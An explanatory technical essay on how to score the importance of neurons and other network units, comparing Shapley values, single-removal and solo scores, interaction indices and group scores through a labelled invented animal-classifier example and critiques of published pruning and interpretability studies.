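Suppose a network with 30 hidden neurons sorts 1,000 photographs into ten equally common kinds of animal. It gets 90% right with every neuron on and 10% with every neuron off, so the Shapley scores add up to 80 percentage points and average 2.7. One neuron responds to stripes, one to grass and one to antlers. All three patterns have high Δ-stability, but a first estimate from ten orderings gives each of these neurons a Shapley score of 1 or less. The table shows possible test results. All the numbers are invented.

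| Measurement | Stripes | Grass | Antlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ-stability | 60 | 150 | 120 |
| First Shapley estimate (10 orderings) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two new estimates (1,000 orderings each) | 1.1, 0.9 | 0.0, 0.0 | 5.7, 6.2 |
| New estimate with mean ablation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Shapley score by class | 10 for zebras, 0 for the rest | 0 for every class | 20 each for deer, moose and reindeer, 0 for the rest |
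| Solo score | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Single-removal score | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Strongest pairwise interactions | −1.1 with each of nine neurons | 0 | +7.5 with each of four neurons |
| Loss when removed with those neurons | 10 | none to test | 30 |

### Repeat the estimate

The first step is to re-estimate the Shapley scores with new orderings, because the later comparisons are only useful if those scores are roughly right. In the example, the new orderings raise the antlers neuron's score from 0 to about 6, so sampling error caused its mismatch.

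The antlers neuron adds 30 points if four particular neurons are already on, and nothing otherwise. It comes after all four in one fifth of the possible orderings, so its true Shapley score is 6. In a sample of ten random orderings, however, it has an 11% chance of never coming after all four. All ten measured contributions are then zero, and so is the standard error calculated from them. A small standard error therefore doesn't remove the need for a second sample.

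If Shapley estimates from new orderings agree with each other and with the first estimate, sampling is probably not the cause of the mismatch. If they disagree with each other, the researcher needs more orderings. More orderings will not remove some errors. For example, truncation affects every ordering, and so does a small set of test examples unless the researcher changes the examples too.

### Match the conditions

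Two scores may also differ because researchers computed them on different data, replaced silenced neurons with different values, or measured different kinds of performance. Changing one of these at a time shows which one matters. Researchers can match all three when comparing Shapley scores with a single-removal score, but only the data when comparing them with an interestingness index, because the index involves no ablation and no measure of performance.

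In the example, mean ablation gives almost the same scores as zero ablation. Suppose the pattern of scores also stays the same when performance is measured by the right animal's lead over its nearest rival instead of by accuracy. If each stripes neuron added separately to the zebra's lead, its score would be much higher on this measure, and the ceiling on accuracy would explain its low score on accuracy. Since the pattern stays the same, the stripes neurons must overlap in some other way.

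### Split the score by class

The test runs already contain the network's output for every photograph, so a researcher can calculate a separate score for each class without running the network again. Dixit and colleagues' Shapley modes work the same way.

The grass neuron's score is zero for every class, so its overall score doesn't hide gains on some classes and losses on others. The neuron could still be useful, because positive contributions in some coalitions could cancel negative ones in others. But if the individual measurements include no case in 2,000 orderings where turning the neuron on changes an answer, the network almost certainly doesn't use it for this task.

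The stripes neuron's score is 10 for zebras and 0 for everything else. Its overall score is low partly because zebras are only a tenth of the photographs. But if the network needs stripes to recognise zebras, 10 is also a low score for zebras, which suggests that other neurons share the credit.

### Compare solo, Shapley and single-removal scores

Once the performance with all neurons on and with all neurons off is known, a neuron's solo and single-removal scores take one new measurement each. The stripes neuron scores 10 alone, 1 on average and 0 when removed, which is the pattern of a duplicate. The antlers neuron scores low alone and high when removed, so it depends on other neurons.

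One can also use these two scores to detect a bad Shapley estimate. The single-removal score has a weight of 1/30 in the Shapley formula, so the antlers neuron's 30 points alone contribute 1 point to its Shapley score. The first estimate of 0 could be right only if the neuron lowered accuracy in other coalitions.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for the connections between parts of a language model. Chen and colleagues remove connections from the intact model, and separately restore them in a model that is processing an altered input. Removing finds all the connections in an AND gate, where a part needs all its inputs, but can miss some in an OR gate, where any one input is enough. The reverse is true of restoring. They therefore classify a connection as AND if only removing finds it, as OR if only restoring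 does, and as additive if both do. This can misclassify an additive connection if one search is stricter than the other, because only the more lenient search may find it.

A unit can score zero on both solo and single-removal tests and still be useful, as the two substitutes in Yu's game are. If a neuron scores lower on single removal than on solo, a later neuron may be opposing it, so the next step is to look at pairs.

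### Measure pairwise interactions

The Shapley interaction index averages the interaction of two units over coalitions of the others:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\Bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\Bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what i and j add to S together, minus the sum of what each would add alone. *Faith-Shap* (2022) calls it a discrete derivative. It is negative for duplicates and positive for units that work only together. According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), Grabisch extended the index to larger groups in 1997. For a group of one, the extended index equals the Shapley value.

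The fraction is the chance that exactly the units in S come before the pair, if the pair enters a random ordering as a single unit. One can therefore estimate the index by sampling orderings and taking four measurements for each. *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure* (2024) develops a sampling method based on orderings. Using the same test examples and replacement values for all four measurements cancels much of the noise.

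The stripes neuron has an interaction of −1.1 with each of nine other neurons. All ten respond to stripes, and any one of them is enough for the network to recognise the zebras. The bracket for two of them is −10 if the other eight are off and 0 if any of the eight is on. The pair comes before all eight in one ninth of the orderings, so the index is −10/9. With only two copies it would have been −10, so having more copies makes each pairwise interaction look weaker.

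Removing two of the ten copies from the intact network would show no interaction, because eight copies remain. This test for redundancy is common because it needs far fewer measurements than the full index, but it is reliable only for pairs.

The sign of an interaction can also be misread. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) removed attention heads and a set of influential neurons from AlphaMed-8B, a medical language model, first separately and then together. The joint effect was 1.8 (24%) smaller than the sum of the separate effects, which the paper calls redundancy. But removing duplicates together does more damage than the sum of their separate removals. A joint effect below the sum suggests instead that the parts need each other, or that the damage has reached a limit. Nobody has repeated the measurement.

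### Remove the suspects together

The most direct test of whether units can replace one another is to remove them together. Removing nine of the ten stripes neurons does no harm, but removing the tenth as well loses 10 points, all on zebras. The mismatch therefore arises because the pattern is useful but ten neurons share the credit for it.

Removing the antlers neuron and its four partners together loses 30 points, no more than removing any one of them alone. The grass neuron has no interactions, so there is no group to test.

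If removing a whole group of units suspected of being substitutes for one another does no harm, the units may be idle, or a unit outside the group may be able to replace them. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), for example, ranked the attention heads of several language models from redundant to synergistic and added noise to the weights of different groups. Disturbing the most synergistic quarter did much more damage than disturbing random heads or the redundant ones. The paper explains the small effect of the redundant heads by arguing that redundancy makes a model robust. But if these heads could replace only one another, disturbing all of them should have damaged whatever function they shared. They may do little for these tasks, or other heads may be able to do the same work.

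### Finding groups in large networks

A language model has too many neurons for a researcher to test every group, so the researcher needs a way to narrow the search. Similar activity is one clue, but it doesn't prove a shared function. Two neurons could respond to exactly the same photographs of stripes while one raises the score for "zebra" and the other raises the score for "tiger", so neither could replace the other. A search for similar activity can also miss a silent backup, because its activity may look nothing like that of the unit it replaces.

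*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) groups the neurons of image classifiers by the features they respond to. For each neuron, the method collects the pieces of images that activate the neuron most strongly and sorts them into clusters, so a neuron that detects both wheels and faces can have a cluster for each. Neurons with similar clusters form a group. The neurons in such a group would be reasonable candidates for joint removal, but grouping by features can't show whether they are interchangeable.

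Descriptions of how units behave can also miss important ones. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user, and found an attention head that mattered when ablated. The head did not stand out on any of six measures, most of which describe where heads attend.

Chowdhury and colleagues search for groups by interaction instead. They further trained three language models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, to rate how well a document matches a search query, then studied neurons in eight middle layers. Their method comes from hedonic games, in which each player prefers some groups to others. Each neuron's preferred partners are the three with which it has the highest interaction scores. An algorithm then divides the layer into groups so that few of the alternative groups it samples would be better for all their members.

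They tried two interaction scores. One uses gradients to approximate the effect of removing two neurons together. The other is high when two neurons have correlated activity but different output weights. Finding the groups on four GPUs took 280 minutes with the first score and 90 with the second.

The first score produced groups with an average pairwise interaction 0.29 higher than k-means clustering, which groups neurons with similar average activity. The ratio of pairwise interactions to the neurons' separate effects was also 0.49 higher. The k-means clusters had negative average interactions, between −0.13 and −0.23, so neurons with similar activity did not generally cooperate.

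It's less certain that the new groups do. Chowdhury and colleagues' formula for forming groups counts duplicates as cooperating, but their formula for evaluating the groups counts them as redundant. If the code matched both formulas, the method should have selected groups that scored badly in the evaluation, so one of the signs is probably a misprint. The results for k-means suggest that the evaluation formula is correct, because neurons with similar activity are more likely to overlap than to need each other. But k-means clusters also have positive ratios on average, even though the ratio and the average interaction have the same numerator. The paper doesn't explain this.

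The removal tests are stronger evidence that the groups matter. To remove a group, Chowdhury and colleagues reset its weights to their values before the extra training. This lowered search quality by 0.14 to 0.17 on a standard 0-to-1 measure, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for clusters based on activity. Group size doesn't explain the difference, since removing random groups with the same range of sizes lowered search quality by only 0.01 to 0.02. A large loss shows that a group is important, but it doesn't show whether the group's members cooperate or duplicate one another.

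Each neuron can belong to only one group, so the method can't represent a neuron that works with different partners on different tasks. It also measures interactions immediately after each layer, so it misses any repair by later layers.

### What score should a group get?

Once a researcher has identified a group, it seems natural to score it as one unit. The group's score can differ from the sum of its neurons' separate scores, as in the earlier example of three neurons that were all necessary. For the ten stripes neurons, both are 10 points.

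Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, propose a different group score and explain exactly when it differs from the sum. They split a model's output into AND interactions, which need all of their members, and OR interactions, which need at least one. With I(T) as the total interaction of the units in T, their score for a group S is

$$\varphi(S)=\sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{|S|}{|T|}\,I(T)$$

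Only interactions that include the whole group count. The sum of the members' Shapley scores also includes their shares of interactions that involve only part of the group, and these shares account for the entire difference.

In the three-neuron game, a and b have one OR interaction worth 40, so their group score is 40, which equals the sum of their Shapley scores. No interaction includes both a and c, so their group score is 0, even though they can produce all 60 points without b. A group score of zero therefore means that the network doesn't use the group as a unit, but the group may still be important.

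The score also depends on how one splits the output. With AND interactions alone, a and b would each have an effect of 40 and the interaction between them would be −40, so their group score would be −40. Zheng and colleagues avoid this by looking for the split with the fewest and smallest interactions.

They also measure what share of the interactions involving any member of a group includes the whole group. In networks trained on artificial functions with known interactions, the share averaged 0.95 for groups that always acted together, 0.59 for groups that sometimes did, and 0.01 for groups that never did. In the language model BERT, "mesmerizing performances" had a share of 0.74, while "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title *Blair Witch* in half, had 0.43. The experiments scored only input variables, such as words, parts of images and stones on a Go board, not groups of neurons.

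### Correcting rankings for overlap

If an engineer keeps only the few neurons with the highest Shapley scores, several of them could be copies of the same neuron, because duplicates have equal scores.

*Redundancy-aware unsupervised ranking based on game theory* (Balestra, Maj and colleagues, 2022) addresses this for collections of gene sets, which are lists of genes with a common biological function. Every gene is worth the same amount, and the sets that contain it share its value equally. The set with the highest Shapley value ranks first. The method then recalculates the value of each remaining set and subtracts a penalty for its overlap with each set already on the list. The penalty is the intersection over union of the two sets.

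Balestra and colleagues tested the method on four collections. In one of them, KEGG, the penalty cut the overlap among the top tenth of sets from 1.95 to 0.02 on their scale, but it also lowered the share of genes those sets covered from 53% to 37%. A weaker penalty, rescaled to match the size of the Shapley values, reduced the overlap to 0.49 and kept the coverage at 50%.

The same correction could work for neurons that stand for formal concepts, with the objects in each extent replacing genes, but the experiments so far cover only gene sets. Once one stripes neuron was on the list, the other nine would each get the maximum penalty. The first would still have to make the list with only a tenth of the group's credit, because the penalty can only lower scores. The penalty could also discard a useful neuron, since two neurons can respond to the same objects but affect the output differently.

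*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) scores a unit by its smallest marginal contribution across coalitions instead of its average one. A duplicate therefore scores zero, because it adds nothing to a coalition that already contains its copy. In one of the paper's examples, the first variable in a chain influences the second, the second influences the third, and the third influences the outcome. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. MinShap gives 0, 0 and 1, because the first two variables add nothing once the third is known.

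The method depends on null monotonicity, which means that if a unit adds nothing to some coalition, it also adds nothing to any larger one. When this holds, a unit with a MinShap score of zero adds nothing to all the others together, so its single-removal score is also zero. MinShap's advantage over single removal is stability. In simulations with 20 input variables, some of them irrelevant, MinShap's selections for the simplest model had an average overlap of 0.98, compared with 0.71 for a standard single-removal method.

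Neural networks can easily violate null monotonicity. The antlers neuron adds nothing until its four partners are on and then adds 30, so its MinShap score is zero even though the network depends on it. The stripes and grass neurons also score zero, so MinShap can't distinguish the three cases in the example. Zheng and Raskutti acknowledge that strong redundancy, nonlinear interactions and changes after ablation can all cause such violations in networks. They tested MinShap only on input variables and left tests on the internal parts of networks to future work.

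### Groups larger than two

Pairwise tests can miss or misrepresent interactions in larger groups. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) uses a model that outputs whether an odd number of its three inputs are on. Any two inputs reveal nothing about the output without the third. Some pairwise indexes miss this interaction because they give every pair a score of zero. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4 or −1/4, depending on the example, which makes it look as if the inputs interact in pairs. The +7.5 between the antlers neuron and each partner is misleading in the same way, because no pair of those five neurons has any effect by itself.

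Aghilar and colleagues instead describe each unit by its solo score and its smallest and largest marginal contributions. They call the solo score minus the smallest contribution redundancy, and the largest contribution minus the solo score synergy. This does separate the three invented neurons, whatever the size of their groups:

| Neuron | Smallest | Solo | Largest | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
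| Stripes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Antlers | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

They applied the method to ten attention heads in GPT-2, on the task of naming the person who receives something, and measured all 1,024 coalitions. One head lowered performance by 0.24 logits when it was the only one of the ten switched on, so it would have looked harmful if judged only by its solo score. In its best coalition, it raised performance by 0.78 logits.

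The smallest of 512 measurements will often be low by chance, so Aghilar and colleagues trust a negative minimum only if it stays below zero after they add two standard deviations, calculated from five sets of prompts. One head that supplies names passed this test with a minimum of −1.21, which they take as a sign that it is a backup. That seems doubtful, because a backup that isn't needed should add zero, not lower performance. A negative minimum is better evidence that the head conflicts with others in some coalitions. Aghilar and colleagues also describe pairs of name-supplying heads as mainly redundant, although their figures show more synergy (0.27) than redundancy (0.17) for these pairs.

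The number of measurements needed rises quickly with the number of units. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* measured every pair and triple of heads in one layer of GPT-2, where 12 heads form 66 pairs and 220 triples. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, which form about 103 million pairs and 491 billion triples. Estimating just one neuron's interaction index with every other neuron in the layer would take 57 million measurements, using 1,000 orderings for each pair. In a model of that size, a researcher can test only a short list of candidates, which may not include the neuron's substitute.

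## Should the Shapley score be the standard for judging the others?

There are good reasons to use the Shapley score as the standard for dividing credit among units, but weaker ones for judging every other score by it. Its supporters argue mainly that no other score satisfies all the axioms for fair division, and that removing the units with the highest Shapley scores usually does more damage than removing the units that other measures rank highest.

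### Removal tests in image classifiers

Ghorbani and Zou ran the best-known removal tests. Switching off the ten filters with the highest Shapley scores lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and switching off 30 left it no better than random guessing. They had to switch off about twice as many filters to do the same damage when they chose them by conductance, the gradient method that follows a path from a blank input to the real one. Both methods took about the same amount of computation.

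The Shapley score also did better in their other comparisons:

| Measurement | Filters chosen by Shapley score | Filters chosen by conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of carousels recognised after removing the top 10 filters for carousels | 20% | 64% |
| The same after removing the top 20 | 8% | 40% |
| Accuracy on a balanced set of faces after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
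| Accuracy on ordinary images after removing the filters that help an attacker most (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

For carousels and three other classes, Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters by weight size, activation size and the effect of removing each filter alone. Overall, the Shapley score was best at finding the filters that the network needed for the class.

Some of these comparisons favoured the Shapley score. Ghorbani and Zou computed it for the same kind of performance they then tested, such as accuracy or the recognition of one class. Conductance, like other gradient scores, can't be computed for accuracy. Weight size doesn't depend on the class, so it was unlikely to identify the filters for carousels. Single removal was a fairer comparison because it used the same performance measure.

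Removing random filters, which did not harm Inception-v3, is also a weak control. The filters with the highest Shapley scores were more common in the early layers, where damage affects every later layer. Removing random filters from the same layers would show whether the score identifies important filters or only important layers.

### Pruning and continual learning

An engineer who prunes a network needs to find units that are harmless to remove together. Adamczewski and colleagues compared rankings, including one based on single removal, with the best possible sets of filters in two small layers. In the ten-filter layer, single removal was slightly better than exact Shapley scores at choosing filters to keep (0.702 against 0.688) and slightly worse at choosing filters to remove (0.916 against 0.944). The paper's conclusion that the Shapley value gives the best possible ranking is therefore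 too strong.

The Shapley score did better in the 20-filter layer, where Adamczewski and colleagues had to estimate it from sampled orderings. For filters to keep, it scored 0.452 and single removal scored 0.332. The gap was smaller for filters to remove, at 0.372 to 0.330. They suggest that single removal does worse in larger layers because more of the filters overlap.

No fixed ranking can be right for every number of removals. If filter 5 is the best single filter to remove, but filters 2 and 7 are the best pair, a ranking that starts with filter 5 can't have filters 2 and 7 as its first two. Adamczewski and colleagues therefore computed the ranking that came closest to matching all the best sets. For removals from the 20-filter layer, this ranking reached 0.74, twice the figure for the estimated Shapley scores.

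They also used Shapley scores to compress larger networks. In one version of the image classifier VGG-16, pruning cut its parameters from 15 million to 3.7 million, while the error rate rose only from 5.36% to 5.67%. But they retrained the network afterward, so the result depends partly on how well the remaining filters could learn to replace the lost ones, which Shapley scores don't measure. They also tried three ways of estimating the scores and reported the best result.

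*Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* uses a Shapley score for each layer to decide how heavily to prune it, and another measure to choose which weights inside the layer to delete. The results depended heavily on the second measure. Deleting weights by size gave LLaMA-7B a perplexity of 15.98 (lower means the model predicts text better). Using Wanda, which multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input, gave 7.06. For OPT-6.7B, perplexity was 308 with weight size and 12 with Wanda.

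Continual learning is a different kind of test because the score decides which filters to protect. After each task, the method in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* freezes the highest-scoring filters so that later training can't change them. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes divided into ten tasks, the network reached 57.82% accuracy when given the task each image came from. The next best method that stored no old data reached 51.36%. Without the task information, the figures were 41.30% and 38.42%. But the paper's comparison of computing requirements lists 39.42% for its own method in what appears to be the same experiment, which would reduce the lead from 2.9 points to 1.

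The paper's most useful comparison is with Winning SubNetworks, which also sets aside part of the network for each task. On small photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), the Shapley method reached 79.76% and Winning SubNetworks 64.00%, and neither forgot earlier tasks. The gap suggests that the choice of units matters a lot, but the two methods differ in more than their importance scores. Repeating the Shapley method with filters chosen by weight size or single removal would test this better.

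### How circular are removal tests?

A Shapley score is an average of removal effects, so a removal test favours it. Ghorbani and Zou silenced filters in the same way when computing the scores and testing them. In Inception-v3, nearly all the credit also came from removing filters from an almost intact network, and the test measures the effect of such removals.

The test is only partly circular, because Ghorbani and Zou kept separate images for testing and removed one chosen set of filters, whereas the score averages over random sets. A Shapley ranking can therefore fail a removal test. Suppose a network has two duplicate neurons, a and b, worth 40 points together, and two independent neurons, c and d, worth 15 points each. The Shapley scores are 20, 20, 15 and 15, and the single-removal scores are 0, 0, 15 and 15. The table shows how many points the network loses when an engineer removes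 neurons from the top or bottom of each ranking.

| Neurons removed | Shapley ranking | Single-removal ranking | Best choice for the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest one, to do the most damage | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Highest two, to do the most damage | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Lowest one, to do the least damage | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest two, to do the least damage | 30 | 40 | 15 |

Each ranking does better at two removal counts, so a test that used only one count could favour either. Neither ranking finds the best pair to delete, which is one duplicate and one independent neuron.

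### Do the axioms fit the question?

Shapley's theorem doesn't prove that the axioms suit every question about importance. The symmetry axiom, for example, requires duplicate neurons to have equal scores. That is fair when dividing credit, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to keep one duplicate and delete the other.

Chang and colleagues object to efficiency, the requirement that the scores add up to the network's total performance. They argue that it makes sense in convex games, which satisfy

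$$v(S)+v(T)\le v(S\cup T)+v(S\cap T)$$

for all coalitions S and T. In a convex game, a unit's contribution never shrinks as the coalition grows. Chang and colleagues prove that this is the same as saying that no pair of units has a negative interaction in any coalition. The Shapley scores of a convex game also lie in its core, the set of divisions that give every group at least as much as it could produce alone.

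The three-neuron game, with its duplicates a and b, is not convex, and its core is empty. Neurons a and b can each produce 40 points alone and c can produce 20, so a division in the core would need at least 100 points, but the whole network produces only 60.

Negative interactions can also come from saturation, as in this example by Chang and colleagues:

$$f=10\,\sigma(7x_1+6x_2)+10\,\sigma(2x_3+0.1x_4),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

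Each x is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. By itself, unit 1 adds 4.99 to the output and unit 3 adds 3.81. But if unit 2 is already on, the first term is close to its maximum and unit 1 adds only 0.02. The Shapley scores are therefore 2.51 for unit 1 and 3.73 for unit 3. Chang and colleagues' alternative score, which leaves out negative interactions, gives 4.99 and 3.81.

Their objection is weaker for neurons than for people. A person who could earn more alone has a reason to leave the group, but a neuron can't choose to leave, so an empty core is not in itself a reason to reject the scores. The example still shows that a unit with a low Shapley score may be able to do a lot when others are off. The alternative score reflects this ability better, but its values can't serve as shares of the network's performance. Chang and colleagues tested it on words and parts of images, not neurons,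 and a standard Shapley method sometimes did better in their image tests.

### Credit for irrelevant inputs

A more serious objection is that Shapley scores can give the most credit to something irrelevant. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove this for the input features of a classifier. They call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the classifier's answer.

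One of their classifiers has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if the fourth input is 1 and exactly two of the first three are 1. When all four inputs are 1, the output is 0. The first three values alone guarantee this, so the fourth input is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley score is 0.17, while the others score −0.12 each.

This happens because v(S) is the classifier's average output when the inputs in S are known and the rest are random. When no inputs are known, the average is 3/16. Learning that the fourth input is 1 raises it to 3/8, so the fourth input gets credit when added to the empty coalition, even though it makes no difference once the first three are known.

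The value function for neurons is different because a researcher actually switches units off and measures performance, but the same problem can occur. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly only if neuron 4 is on and exactly two of neurons 1, 2 and 3 are on. The intact network gets the image wrong, and removing neuron 4 doesn't change that. Neuron 4 adds 1 whenever it comes third in an ordering, which happens a quarter of the time, so its Shapley score is 1/4. The other three score −1/12 each.

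So the result carries over to neurons, but neuron 4's score isn't a mistake. If neuron 1 were off, the network would need neuron 4 to get the image right, and the Shapley score is meant to include such cases. The score misleads only if someone uses it to explain why the intact network gave its answer. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that classifiers with this problem exist for every number of inputs from four up, but they don't show how common the problem is in trained networks. Neuron scores are usually averaged over many images, so an irrelevant neuron could rank first only if the same pattern occurred in many of them.

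Two of the same researchers later defended the Shapley formula itself. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame only the value function in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) does the same. Suppose v(S) is 1 if knowing the inputs in S guarantees the answer and 0 otherwise. In the four-input example, the first three inputs then score 1/3 each and the fourth scores 0. These scores fit the condition in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) that a feature should score 0 if and only if it is irrelevant.

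One could define a similar value function for neurons, but it would be practical only in very small networks, because a researcher would have to check, for each coalition, whether the answer stays the same under every on-off combination of the remaining neurons. The scores would also measure how much each neuron helps determine the network's answer, even a wrong one, rather than how much it helps the network perform well.

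### Agreement as a rival standard

If no single score is the right standard, one could trust the neurons that many methods choose. Fan and colleagues proposed this for concept neurons because they found the usual test biased. That test trains a classifier on the chosen neurons and checks how well it recognises the concept. With 30 neurons from BERT, the classifier was 95% accurate on parts of speech when Ridge chose the neurons, 92% when Probeless chose them and 81% when they were random. But Ridge also ranks neurons by the weights of a classifier, so the test may favour it. When Fan and colleagues instead scored six methods by agreement with a combined vote, Probeless came first and Ridge fifth.

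Voting helps only if the methods make different mistakes. Suppose three methods each miss one important neuron in five. If their errors are unrelated, a majority vote will miss about 10% of important neurons. If they all miss the same neurons, the vote will miss 20%, no better than one method alone. Mean activation, gradients and single removal all miss silent backup neurons, so agreement among those three would be no evidence that such a neuron is useless.

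*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested single methods and a consensus by removing rows of weights from five language models, which meant setting them to zero. Each row produces one output value within a layer. The paper didn't test Shapley scores, so its results don't show how those scores would compare. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after removing the 30% of rows that each method ranked lowest. The last column is the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and from 128.

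| Ranking method | Perplexity after removal | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | – |
| Weight size | 1,050,000 | – |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 0.994 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 830 | 0.913 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 0.965 |
| Average of the LRP and integrated-gradients ranks | 66 | 0.945 |

Integrated gradients and LRP, which passes credit for the output back through the network one layer at a time, did far better than weight size and mean activation. A model that guessed at random among Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000. By that standard, removing the rows that mean activation rated least important destroyed the model. That ranking hardly changed between samples, so a ranking can be stable and still be wrong.

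Removing the highest-ranked 30% of neurons left the model unusable under every method, including random selection. Eswar and colleagues compare the resulting perplexities, but these run into the millions and are weak evidence of which ranking is better. Removing fewer neurons would give a more informative comparison.

The combined ranking did best on four of the five models and about equalled integrated gradients on the fifth. This seems to support consensus, though agreement accounts for only part of the gain over LRP. When Eswar and colleagues shuffled the integrated-gradients ranks before averaging, perplexity still fell from LRP's 830 to 119. Random rows from the same layers as LRP's choices gave a perplexity of 459, so LRP's choice of rows within those layers was worse than chance. For integrated gradients, the same control raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, so its choice of rows did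 matter.

Removing only the rows that both methods ranked lowest gave a perplexity of 10.7. Removing only the rows chosen by LRP but not by integrated gradients gave 28. Both results are better than the combined ranking's 66. Eswar and colleagues suggest that disagreement between methods may carry useful information. If each of these lists contained only part of LRP's original choice, a simpler explanation is that fewer rows were removed, which normally does less damage. To settle this, the test would have to remove equal numbers of rows.

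### Which score suits which purpose?

The Shapley score is the best choice for assigning credit. Someone who wants to say what share of a model's accuracy comes from each expert needs a fair way to divide the total, and the Shapley axioms define one. The shares still depend on the performance measure and on what replaces a silenced unit, so a researcher should report both.

The single-removal score is better for locating a single point of failure because it directly measures the loss if one unit fails. In the animal classifier example, the antlers neuron had a Shapley score of only 6, but the network lost 30 points without it. Researchers should measure the loss for each class as well as overall.

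An engineer pruning a network needs to test the whole set of neurons they plan to delete. A Shapley or gradient ranking can supply candidates, but these may not be harmless to remove together. One option is to delete the unit with the lowest single-removal score, recalculate the scores and repeat. In the four-neuron example, this deletes one duplicate and then one independent neuron, which is the best possible pair. The method can still miss a pair of units that work only together, because each has a high removal score until the other is deleted. For large networks, an alternative is to search for good sets directly, as Matryoshka attribution does.

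None of these scores is enough to describe what a unit represents. Mutual information can show how closely a neuron's activity follows a known label, and an interestingness index can describe the pattern behind a concept neuron. If there is no label, a researcher can look at the inputs that activate the unit most strongly. Shapley scores can help researchers choose which units to examine first, as they did with Ghorbani and Zou's zebra filters.
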